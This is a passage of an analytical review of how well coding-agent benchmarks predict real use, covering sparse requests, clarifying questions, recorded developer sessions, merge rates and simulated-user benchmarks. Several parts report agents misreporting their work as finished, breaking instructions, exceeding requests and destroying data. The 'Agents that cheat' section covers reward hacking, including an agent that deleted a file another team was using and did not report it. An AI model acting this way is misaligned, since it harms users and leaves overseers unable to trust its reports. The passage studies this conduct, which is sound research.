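The typed requests are 718 opening messages from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They average 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks. The requests are longer than the percentages suggest, probably because some users paste in long error messages, which count as part of the problem statement.

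The researchers also removed messages that people had not written themselves. Of the 1,589 opening requests to write or debug code, 523 were plans that Claude Code had produced in its planning mode. Agents worked from these plans too, and a plan presumably contains more detail than a typed request. The 88% therefore applies to requests that people typed, and probably overstates how often an agent starts with so little detail.

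To make a sparse request, GPT-5.4 first assigns each sentence of the original issue to a category. It then rewrites the text in the casual, imperative style most common among real users, leaving code and error messages unchanged. With every category kept, the temperature report might become: "Fix average(), it crashes with a division-by-zero error when there are no readings. Should return None. Run average([]) to see it. Python 3.13, Ubuntu. Started after Sunday's power cut." With only the problem statement kept, the agent would get just the first sentence, but the hidden test would still require the function to return `None`.

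### Seven models on sparse requests

The method requires issues that contain every category, which left 381 of 1,229 tasks, made up of 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. These were harder for DeepSeek V4 Pro than the excluded tasks. It solved 53.9% of them from the original text, compared with 63.0% of the rest. The researchers ran seven models three times on each version of the tasks, all in mini-swe-agent.

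| Model | Original requests (rank) | Sparse requests (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% (1st) | 45.9% (1st) |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% (2nd) | 43.5% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% (3rd) | 41.6% (4th) |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% (4th) | 44.0% (2nd) |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% (5th) | 40.7% (5th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% (6th) | 36.7% (6th) |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% (7th) | 30.1% (7th) |

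Every model solved fewer tasks from the sparse requests. Scores fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or about 14% of the original score. They fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Most agents also took slightly more steps, which suggests that they explored the code to make up for the missing information and only partly succeeded.

The models' ranking held up better than their pass rates. The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, and the only models to change places had been within a point of each other on the original requests. *RealSWE* overstates the importance of this change. It reports that MiMo V2.5 Pro gained significantly on Qwen3.7 Plus (p = 0.04), but seven models make 21 pairs, so we would expect about one result that strong by chance alone. The gain is 3.7 points if a task counts as solved when at least two of the three runs succeed, but only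 1.5 points in the average pass rates. Someone choosing between the two models would learn more from their costs, which were 6.5 cents a task for MiMo and 16.1 cents for Qwen.

The true drop for feature requests is probably larger than the small one measured. Before sorting the text into categories, the researchers merged each SWE-bench Pro issue with the list of requirements that Scale AI had added to it. In a feature request, a requirement looks much like a description of the feature, so much of the list probably remained in the "bare" version. The agents also received Scale AI's list of function names, where there was one. At least 121 of the 189 feature requests come from SWE-bench Pro, because Verified contains only 68. Deng and colleagues measured a much larger drop when they removed both the requirements and the names.

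The seven models do not include any of the strongest available at the time, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3. Better models might infer more from the surrounding code. In this sample, though, models with higher scores lost more points, and all seven lost a broadly similar share of their original score (10% to 16%).

### One sentence, eight points

To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed one category at a time from the bug reports and tested four of the models on them. These are the averages across the four.

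| What the bug report contained | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| The original text | 56.3% |
| All five categories, in casual style | 56.2% |
| The same, without additional information | 54.5% |
| Also without the environment | 55.2% |
| Also without reproduction steps | 54.4% |
| The problem statement alone | 46.4% |

Casual wording made no difference to the average score on bug fixes and lowered it by 1.8 points on feature requests, but none of the eight comparisons between styles was statistically significant. Removing the environment, the reproduction steps and additional information from bug-fix requests lowered the average score by 1.8 points. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered it by a further 8.0 points, a significant loss for all four models. Leaving the motivation out of feature requests lowered the average score by 3.4 points, though only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear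 loss individually.

A user who adds a short statement of the expected behavior, such as "should return None", recovers most of the performance lost with a sparse request. Reproduction steps take longer to write and helped much less on average, although some bugs may be impossible to find without them.

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) had already rewritten benchmark issues to look like developers' messages, using patterns from real conversations with coding assistants. They changed several properties of each issue at once, and *RealSWE* objects that this makes it hard to tell which change caused a fall in the score. This matters more to someone designing a better interface than to someone forecasting performance, because real users also omit details and write casually at the same time. If style matters as little as the newer experiment suggests, missing information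 probably explains most of the fall under the older method too.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

A human contractor who received the one-line temperature request could ask what `average()` should return, but the agents in *RealSWE* had nobody to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) let agents ask questions. GPT-4o condensed the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries, and a second copy of GPT-4o played the user. This simulated user had the complete issue and answered only from it. If the issue didn't contain the answer, it replied that it did not have the information. It was also told which files needed changing.

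When the instructions required models to ask questions, every model did significantly better than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Sonnet 4 typically explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions whose answers were not in the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some about things it could have looked up, and then often searched the code again for what the user had just told it.

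Unless prompted to, the models almost never asked questions. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly presented the full or the condensed issue and recorded whether the model asked anything in its first three turns. The model was right if it asked about a condensed issue or didn't ask about a full one, so always asking or never asking would be right half the time. Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time when told that it could ask if anything was unclear, and 89% when told that questions were critical to success, though even then it asked nothing on 18% of the condensed issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement. Under the strongest wording, it asked needless questions on 36% of the full issues.

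Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any of the three instructions. Its score on ordinary SWE-bench tasks is comparable to Sonnet 4's, so a buyer relying on that benchmark would have treated them as equals. Given vague requests, Sonnet 4 would often have asked for clarification, whereas Qwen 3 Coder would have guessed every time. This is better evidence than the small change in rankings in *RealSWE* that models with similar pass rates can differ in ways users would notice.

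The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and asking questions seems to be a skill that developers can improve. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes a system that separates the search for missing information from the writing of code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on condensed Verified issues, it solved 69.4% of tasks, while a standard single agent solved 61.2%. The system also asked less on simple tasks than on complex ones. In *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a model rewarded during training for asking well learned to ask better questions and passed more tasks, including in domains outside its training.

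*CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents still often fail to ask necessary questions, whether they use Edwards and Schuster's method or are simply told to ask when they need to. It tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, but on self-contained programming problems rather than whole projects.

Guessing can also do damage that a pass rate doesn't measure. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for running live computer systems, and separates safe successes from actions that affect the wrong target or exceed what the user authorised. When the instruction left the target unclear, agents typically failed by acting on the wrong one. Restarting the wrong server may cause an outage, which is more serious than the failed test that results from a bad guess about `average()`.

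### When only the client knows the answer

How much a missing detail hurts an agent's performance depends heavily on where else the agent could find it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software commissions on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents build new software from an incomplete brief, so they have little existing code to consult. The software is graded with tests written for the benchmark rather than taken from a merged pull request.

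GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the commissions when it couldn't ask questions, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%, respectively. The 14% relative loss in *RealSWE* looks small by comparison. An agent working on a project like Django can infer what its developers would want from years of conventions, documentation and similar functions, whereas a client may never have written her preferences down.

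The 6% may understate how useful an agent that doesn't ask would be, because the tests require the software to start in a particular way and to accept and produce particular formats. An agent that chooses a different but sensible format fails completely, where a client might have asked for a small change. The experiment also doesn't show whether agents would ask unprompted, because the instructions told them to clarify these details.

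Asking questions recovered only part of the loss, even though a supervising model checked every reply for accuracy and completeness. Some of the remaining loss came from misunderstanding. Even after the simulated client had fully explained a requirement, the nine models Li and colleagues tested described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the commissions.

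Agents can also miss requirements that a careful reader would recover without asking anyone. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) took 163 tasks from merged pull requests in 31 Python and Java projects and left the original issues unchanged. They used the code, the discussion and the accepted change to list the requirements that each issue leaves unstated, about 4.5 per task. One task is to fix a bug in OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, which strips spaces from the ends of values in tab-separated files even when the user has turned that setting off. The issue doesn't mention that the handling of comma-separated files should stay the same, but a competent programmer would assume it.

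The agents in *SWE-RPG* could not ask questions either, and they solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A language model compared each failed run with the list and decided where the run first went wrong. Missed requirements were the largest group of failures for most of the 18 combinations of agent and model, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. The method favours that result somewhat, because it counts a run with both a missed requirement and bad code under the earlier fault. The list also comes partly from the accepted change, so some "missed requirements" may be reasonable decisions that the maintainers did not make.

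### Fair grades or realistic requests

The same doubt applies to every test that pairs a vague request with a fixed grader. OpenAI counted underspecified prompts among the defects in SWE-bench Pro. *RealSWE* produces underspecified prompts on purpose, so some of its tasks would presumably be broken by OpenAI's standard.

OpenAI considers a vague prompt defective only if it omits something that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. Its investigating agents could read the project's code, which helped them tell such defects from ordinary ambiguity. The OpenRefine task is merely ambiguous, since a sensible reader would leave comma-separated files alone. The one-line temperature request is defective because nothing in the code favours `None` over an error message.

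Defective tasks are worth removing because they make grading unfair. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, describes such tasks as measuring a model's "ability to read maintainers' minds". Vaguer requests also give a bigger advantage to an agent that remembers the gold patch, because it doesn't need the user to describe the desired behaviour. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder filled gaps in the condensed issues from its internal knowledge, and they suspected that this inflated its score. Sparse requests therefore probably lower scores less on public tasks like these than they would on a company's private code.

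But users still write the kinds of defective requests that benchmark builders remove. If only 5% of people who report a bug to an agent describe the expected behavior, a benchmark in which nearly three quarters do so leaves out much of what agents must handle. Strict filtering can also remove tasks that test a useful skill. Reviewers who read only the issue might consider the OpenRefine report incomplete, even though a developer would want an agent that handles it well.

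Even when the requests are realistic, the grades don't necessarily reflect what users want, because the hidden tests check for what one project's maintainers settled on. Somebody who types a short request may want exactly that, be happy with any sensible fix, or not have thought about it yet. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the tasks from the original requests and 45.9% from the sparse ones. If users always wanted what the maintainers chose, 45.9% would be the better estimate of success on the first attempt. If they would accept any reasonable reading of the request, the true figure would be higher, perhaps close to 53.9%.

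Either way, the range is only eight points, compared with METR's adjusted gap of 24 points between hidden tests and maintainers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, and the requirements left over from SWE-bench Pro cause the eight-point figure to understate the range. Still, for bugs in established open-source projects, who judges the result seems to affect the success rate more than how fully the user describes the problem. The commissions in *SWE-Clar* suggest the opposite for new software.

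Letting agents ask questions makes the grade fairer, because any agent can then get the missing answer by asking. But it assumes that the user knows the answer. In the temperature project nobody did at first, so a question on the first day would have got "I'm not sure". Real clients seem to fall between knowing every answer at the start and knowing none. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, about 69% of the requirements missing from the brief came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation, and the rest emerged later.

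Another option is to grade against the purpose of the change instead of the maintainers' exact choice, much as Gorinova and colleagues propose. For `average([])`, the tests could check that the nightly report still runs and doesn't show a false temperature. Returning zero or halting with an error would fail, for the reasons the maintainers gave, but `None` or any other clear marker for a missing value would pass. Someone would have to decide which readings are reasonable for each task, which takes much more work than copying tests from a pull request. Rerunning the sparse requests against tests like these would show how many of the eight points lost when the desired behaviour was left out came from fixes that a user would have accepted.

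## Case 5: records of real coding sessions

In April, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) released *SWE-chat*, the source of the typed requests in *RealSWE*, and they have kept adding to it. By September it contained almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects. Each session includes one conversation between a user and an agent, and everything the agent did. The users typed more than 229,000 prompts, and the agents took about two million actions, such as opening a file or running a command. Benchmarks are supposed to predict performance on this kind of work, and some researchers have already turned *SWE-chat* sessions into new benchmarks.

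The developers had all installed and enabled a logging tool from the company Entire. Whenever one of them makes a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, the tool stores the session transcript and links it to the commit. It also records which committed lines the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues replay the agent's edits in order and compare the result with the commit to determine whether each line survived, the agent replaced it, or a person changed or deleted it.

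### What developers use agents for

A language model sorted the prompts by their main purpose. The most common specific purpose, at 18.2%, was understanding existing code or behaviour. Version control accounted for 12.6%, and new code and debugging for 12.1% each. Another 31.5% went into a catch-all category. One bug fix may involve separate prompts to ask about the code, change it and commit the change, so these percentages don't show how much of developers' work a benchmark of bug fixes and features leaves out. But the pass rate on such a benchmark doesn't directly measure how well an agent explains code.

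In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. In 25.0% it wrote none, and in the remaining 33.9% the person and the agent both contributed. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in the most recent months. A session in which the agent wrote none of the committed code may have been a success, because the developer may have wanted only an explanation or help finding a bug. Hidden tests could not grade the agent's work in such a session, because none of the committed code would be the agent's.

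Most users kept the same goal throughout a session. The most common type of user, the "expert nitpicker", corrected how the agent pursued that goal. Users changed the goal in 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others. The model that assigned these types agreed with human labels only 69% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Successful sessions full of objections

Three of the results look hard to reconcile. Sessions mostly went well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 for success. Yet only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit, and users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of their prompts. (Pushback alone was 45.7%.)

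The three figures count sessions, lines of code and prompts, and a single session can do well on one measure and badly on the others. Suppose a developer on the temperature project asks an agent to stop `average()` from crashing. The agent adds two lines, which check for an empty list and return 0. She rejects the zero, so the agent rewrites the second line to give an error message. She rejects that too, and the agent changes the line to `return None`. She then tells it to commit. Two of her four prompts were pushback, and two of the four lines the agent wrote survived. She got what she wanted, so the session would probably score above 90, but a benchmark that allowed one attempt would have recorded a failure.

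The scoring rules help explain the high success rate. A score of 50 to 69 means the agent made real progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place, so "at least 50" includes sessions that didn't fully succeed. The scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also instructed to give a lot of weight to how the session ended, so a session in which the agent struggled for a long time could still score well if it ended well.

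Pushback includes both complaints that the code is broken and changes of direction such as "on second thought, skip the tests". An agent that did exactly what its user asked can therefore receive the same mark as one that edited the wrong file.

People deleted or chose not to commit 29.8% of the code the agents wrote, which accounts for most of the lost code. The agents themselves overwrote another 8.1%. Some deleted code might have come back in another form, so Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not reappear at all. A discarded attempt can still be useful. In the temperature example, seeing `return 0` made the developer realise that she didn't want it.

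### Missing sessions and uncertain labels

If a developer throws away everything the agent did, she makes no commit and the session never enters the record. Baumann and colleagues calculate how these missing sessions could change the average success score of 73.2. If they made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. By the same arithmetic, the share of sessions scoring at least 50 would fall from 87.5% to 79% and 61%, respectively. Nobody knows how many sessions developers abandon, so we can't tell from the record how successful agents are in deployment, even for the developers it covers.

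Those users are also unusual. They adopted a new tool early, work on public projects and agreed to publish their conversations. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. Programmers working on a bank's old, undocumented private code might have very different experiences.

The mix of users and agents has also changed. In the April release, 85% of sessions used Claude Code and 44.3% of agents' code survived. By September, the record had more than three times as many projects, Claude Code's share had fallen to 69%, and 59.4% of agents' code survived. Better agents may explain some of this 15-point rise, but the new projects may too, so a rise in pass rates alongside it would not show that the benchmark had predicted it.

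The labels are another source of error. To save money, Baumann and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to identify pushback. It was right on about 79% of 100 prompts that people had also labelled. If it mislabels about 21% of prompts with pushback and the same share of those without, the true rate is about 43%, close to the published 45.7%. The true rate could be as low as 25% if every error was a false report of pushback, or as high as 67% if every error was a missed case.

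The success scores are more reliable for ranking sessions than for measuring their absolute level of success, as were the judges' scores in K-Bench. Two people who rated the same 90 sessions ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Their agreement on the actual scores was only 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The human raters broadly agreed with the model, since they scored 88 of 100 sessions at 50 or above.

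### What users object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what went wrong when developers objected. They combined 5,785 sessions from the April release of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers exported using SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents. Most of the SpecStory sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, while those in SWE-chat were on the command line.

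GPT-5.4 labelled the sessions in three passes. It first read each session and listed the episodes in which a developer had visibly corrected the agent or complained, with quotations as evidence. In the second pass it discarded episodes that the evidence didn't support, which reduced the total from 29,896 to 16,118. In many of the discarded episodes, the model had flagged a problem that hadn't visibly bothered the developer. In the third pass it labelled what had gone wrong, why, how much harm resulted and who fixed the problem.

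| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer meant | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete when the database lacked a column it needed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
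| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Joined two commands in a way the user's system didn't accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. Hidden tests are good at catching faulty code, and they may catch a misdiagnosis or a misreading if it leads to the wrong behaviour. They don't check whether the agent's final message was true, and they would rarely detect that it had ignored a request to ask before making changes. Two agents with the same pass rate could therefore differ in much of what these developers complained about. However, the table probably understates how often faulty code occurs. Tang and colleagues point out that developers often fix small coding errors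 without mentioning them in the conversation.

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these 11, an agent helping to set up passwordless login made changes that destroyed existing users' data.

Two people reviewed 200 of the episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 matched experts' labels for what had gone wrong 84% of the time, but matched their labels for the severity of the damage only 64% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the whole process on 500 sessions, it still found hard-to-reverse damage in fewer than 2% of episodes. Such damage is evidently rare, but the 0.07% figure is too precise to rely on.

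Tang and colleagues also report that 91.5% of the visible fixes came only after the developer pushed back, but this doesn't show that agents seldom correct themselves. The figure is largely a result of how they defined an episode. If an agent corrects its own mistake before the user objects, there is usually no episode to count. The conversations also show a fix in only 9.3% of episodes, because people tend to report failures but move on without comment after a success.

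The two studies report very different failure rates from overlapping data. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per user message in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues found pushback on nearly half of prompts, a rate roughly nine times as high. In Tang and colleagues' study, one episode can include several complaints, and those with weak evidence were dropped. Baumann and colleagues also counted changes of direction. Both definitions are reasonable, but a researcher checking whether an 80% pass rate matches the success rate in deployment could get very different answers depending on which one they used.

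### Trends without a ranking

Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or falsely reporting success. One possible explanation is that companies train agents on whether their code passes tests, while honesty and obedience to small instructions are harder to reward automatically.

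Over a later period, January to September 2026, Baumann and colleagues found that pushback and interruptions stayed roughly constant, while the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose steeply in the eight months to July. Agents could have improved in deployment even though the rate of pushback didn't change. The share of sessions that were vibe coding more than doubled in the same period, so developers were probably handing over more of the work, and people who delegate harder jobs may object just as often to a better agent. The same difficulty arises in the National Research Council's example of a supervisor who gives her best workers the important jobs. To measure improvement, researchers would need to hold the difficulty of the requests constant, which they can't do with either record.

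These sessions also cannot show whether benchmarks rank models correctly. Correlating pass rates with success in deployment requires several models doing comparable work, however many sessions there are. SpecStory's exports don't identify the model, and Claude models produced 94.9% of the labelled responses in the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used, so they did not compare models.

### Merge rates in public projects

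Pull requests are a different kind of record. Each has a clear decision at the end and a named agent, though the agent's name doesn't always identify the model behind it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes the main dataset, AIDev, which collects pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Gorinova and colleagues compared benchmark scores with acceptance rates from an early version of AIDev.

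*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that the merge rate among 33,596 of these pull requests depended heavily on the type of work.

| Type of change | Merge rate |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% |
| Automatic tests and checks | 79% |
| Build settings | 74% |
| Bug fixes | 64% |
| Performance improvements | 55% |

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports merge rates similar to those in the table, with 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance. It suggests that agents may do better on well-structured tasks, and that reviewers may be less strict about documentation. In either case, an agent's overall merge rate depends on what people ask it to do. At the rates in the table, an agent that made four documentation changes for every bug fix would have 80% of its work merged, while an equally good agent with the opposite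 mix would have 68% merged.

In the larger dataset, projects merged 82.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 65.2% from Cursor, 59.0% from Claude Code, 53.8% from Devin and 43.0% from GitHub Copilot. Codex opened about two thirds of all the pull requests, so the combined merge rate of 71% mostly reflects its results. The merge rate for the other four agents together was 51%.

The gaps between agents also vary between studies. Codex leads Copilot by 40 points in Ehsani and colleagues' study, and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) shows almost the same gap, with averages of 83% and 45%. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* the lead is only 10 points, 77.9% to 68.0%. The studies presumably select and count pull requests differently. For example, leaving out requests that are still open raises the merge rate of an agent with many unfinished ones. The timing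 of pull requests could matter as well. If one agent opens a pull request as soon as it starts and another waits until its user has approved the result, the second will have a higher merge rate even if its code is no better.

### Code that people accept without checking

Criterion contamination, where something other than the quality of the work affects the outcome measure, is hard to avoid in these data. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites 2014 research on 659,501 pull requests, all of which predate coding agents. An author's past involvement in a project and social connections to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. When a trusted developer submits an agent's code, that code presumably gets some of the same advantage. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes a comparison that reduces this problem by looking at the same authors in the same projects.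 Their pull requests made with Claude Code were still merged less often than the ones they wrote themselves.

Rejections can be just as misleading. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that the main reasons in a hand-labelled sample were that reviewers had abandoned the pull request, that it duplicated other work, or that it failed the build or the tests. Only the last is clearly a fault in the code.

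Some merges involve little visible review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests by agents, all in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub bookmarks). Of these, 1,249 (11%) had no comment from a human. Someone may have read them carefully and had nothing to add, or approved them without reading, and we can't tell which from the record. The amount of review also differs between agents. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Copilot's pull requests averaged 4.94 reviews and Codex's averaged 1.39. Copilot may have been given harder tasks, used in stricter projects or trusted less.

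Suppose that careful reviewers would accept half of the changes from each of two equally good agents, and that developers merge every change they don't read. If they read 20% of the first agent's changes and 80% of the second's, the merge rates will be 90% and 60%. If they trust the first agent more because it leads a public benchmark, the benchmark will appear to have predicted a 30-point difference that it helped to cause. METR's blind review was much less open to this bias.

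Survival rates have the same weakness. In SWE-chat, users kept 65.0% of the agent's code when vibe coding and 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that vibe coders may have received better code or may have checked it less. They also ran an automatic security scanner on the projects before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 possible weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when users and the agent shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. A third of the findings came from a single rule about settings for automated workflows, so the totals aren't a count of exploitable holes. Still, vibe coding had both the higher survival rate and the most security warnings per added line, which is a good reason not to treat survival as a measure of quality.

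All of these measures are also incomplete (a problem called criterion deficiency) because they stop before the code's later quality is known. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterward.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also get its work accepted by cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and warns that neither people nor language models detect it reliably. If nobody notices the cheating, the result counts as good work in a merge rate or a survival rate.

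The security company Gray Swan measures this behaviour directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

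Pass rates do little to predict such differences. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were only seven points apart on FrontierCode 1.1, but in Gray Swan's test Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but not nearly wide enough to explain that gap.

The tracker tests models on scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, so a rate of 50.9% doesn't mean that Grok 4.7 cheats on half of the jobs developers give it. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

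How often agents cheat depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. A cheating rate measured on one set of tasks could therefore be far too high or too low for a particular team, depending on its instructions and on what its agents can see of one another's work.

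Field evidence on cheating is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, sorted by a language model and not verified. It classes 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Tang and colleagues rated only 0.07% of their episodes as hard to reverse. The definitions differ, and people are also much more likely to post about an agent that destroyed their data than about one that misunderstood a request. The collection shows what can go wrong, but it can't show how often, because it doesn't count uneventful sessions.

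## Case 6: tasks that unfold over many requests

Recorded sessions are full of users who reveal what they want a little at a time and change their minds when they see the result, and of code that already contains the agent's earlier decisions. A task cut from a merged pull request leaves out both. In the temperature project, a developer might ask an agent to fix `average()` on Monday and to write a weekly report on Tuesday, and the report depends on what the agent decided about days without readings. A benchmark would start the weekly report from code that people had written, reviewed and corrected. In deployment, the agent would start from the code it left on Monday, including any mistakes nobody had noticed.

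Several benchmarks from 2026 restore one or the other. Those that restore the user have a language model play the developer, because researchers can't ask people to repeat the same conversation with every new agent.

### Three simulated users

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turns all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified into conversations. The agent starts with a short request, based on the issue's title with any decisive details removed, and has to ask for the rest. Llama 3.3 70B simulates the user. It has the full text of the issue and an assigned personality, but not the gold patch or the hidden tests, and it can't run code. The original hidden tests grade the agent's final change.

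On a sample of 50 tasks, King and Flanigan replaced every user reply after the opening request with a message that the user was unavailable, and pass rates fell by 10 to 28 points. In a harness they designed for dialogue, GPT-5-mini did as well as the larger GPT-5, at 58.8% and 58.0%. GPT-5 often asked more than it needed to. In one conversation it sent a long list of questions, the user answered two, and GPT-5 never followed up on the one whose answer determined whether its fix was right.

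King and Flanigan conclude that strong coding ability doesn't always go with strong dialogue ability, but the tie is limited evidence for this. GPT-5 led by 13 points in the ordinary OpenHands harness, but the main results don't include the same agents working from the full issues, so they don't show how much of GPT-5's lead the dialogue removed.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks both as single requests and over many requests. It uses 75 tasks with many layered requirements, 25 each from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE-Atlas. The simulated user, modelled on the "expert nitpicker" of SWE-chat, has the complete original instructions, including the exact names that the tests rely on, but not the tests. The user starts with a vague request, looks through the agent's files after each round, and adds or corrects requirements one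 at a time. The original grader then scores the final code.

| Model | All requirements at once (rank) | Requirements revealed by a simulated user (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% (1st) | 26.7% (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% (2nd) | 24.7% (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% (3rd) | 17.3% (4th) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% (4th) | 14.7% (5th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% (5th) | 18.8% (3rd) |

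The two best models lost about half their score but remained the top two. Sonnet 4.6 moved from fifth to third, although the bottom three scores in the second column are too close to rank. The gaps between models changed more than their order did. Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by 29 points when the agents had all the requirements at once, and by 8 points when they had to work with a user.

Most of the loss remains even without the nitpicking. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user that gave the requirements when asked, and the two best models still scored only 29.3% each. One possible reason is that the tests require exact names and formats, which can get lost when a simulated user rephrases the instructions. In an audit of 287 failed attempts, technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the faults that a language model identified. Another 12% were requirements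 that the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a flaw in the benchmark rather than in the agent.

For the third benchmark, *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) filtered 11,260 recordings of real sessions down to 109 whose starting code they could restore and whose results they could check. For each session, the simulated user has a summary of what the real user wanted, the messages that user sent, and what prompted each message. After each of the agent's turns, it stays silent by default but can send a question, a correction or a new requirement. If the real user complained that the agent had edited the wrong file, the simulated user should complain only if the new agent makes the same mistake.

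Wu and colleagues supplement tests with a weighted list of goals, which a language model writes for each task. A second step scores the final code against the list, and 0.85 out of 1 counts as a pass. They also count how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the time with 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of seven models, passed 40% with 2.17. Across the seven, pass rates and corrections had a correlation of −0.92. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because an agent that gets the work wrong will usually both fail the task and need correcting.

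The code changes from the original sessions passed only 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining the cause of a bug, can't be met by changing code. The highest achievable score is therefore below 100%, and a score of 63% understates how much of the achievable work an agent did. The tasks also have no version with a single complete request, so SWE-Together can rank agents in conversation but can't measure how misleading an ordinary pass rate would have been.

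### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

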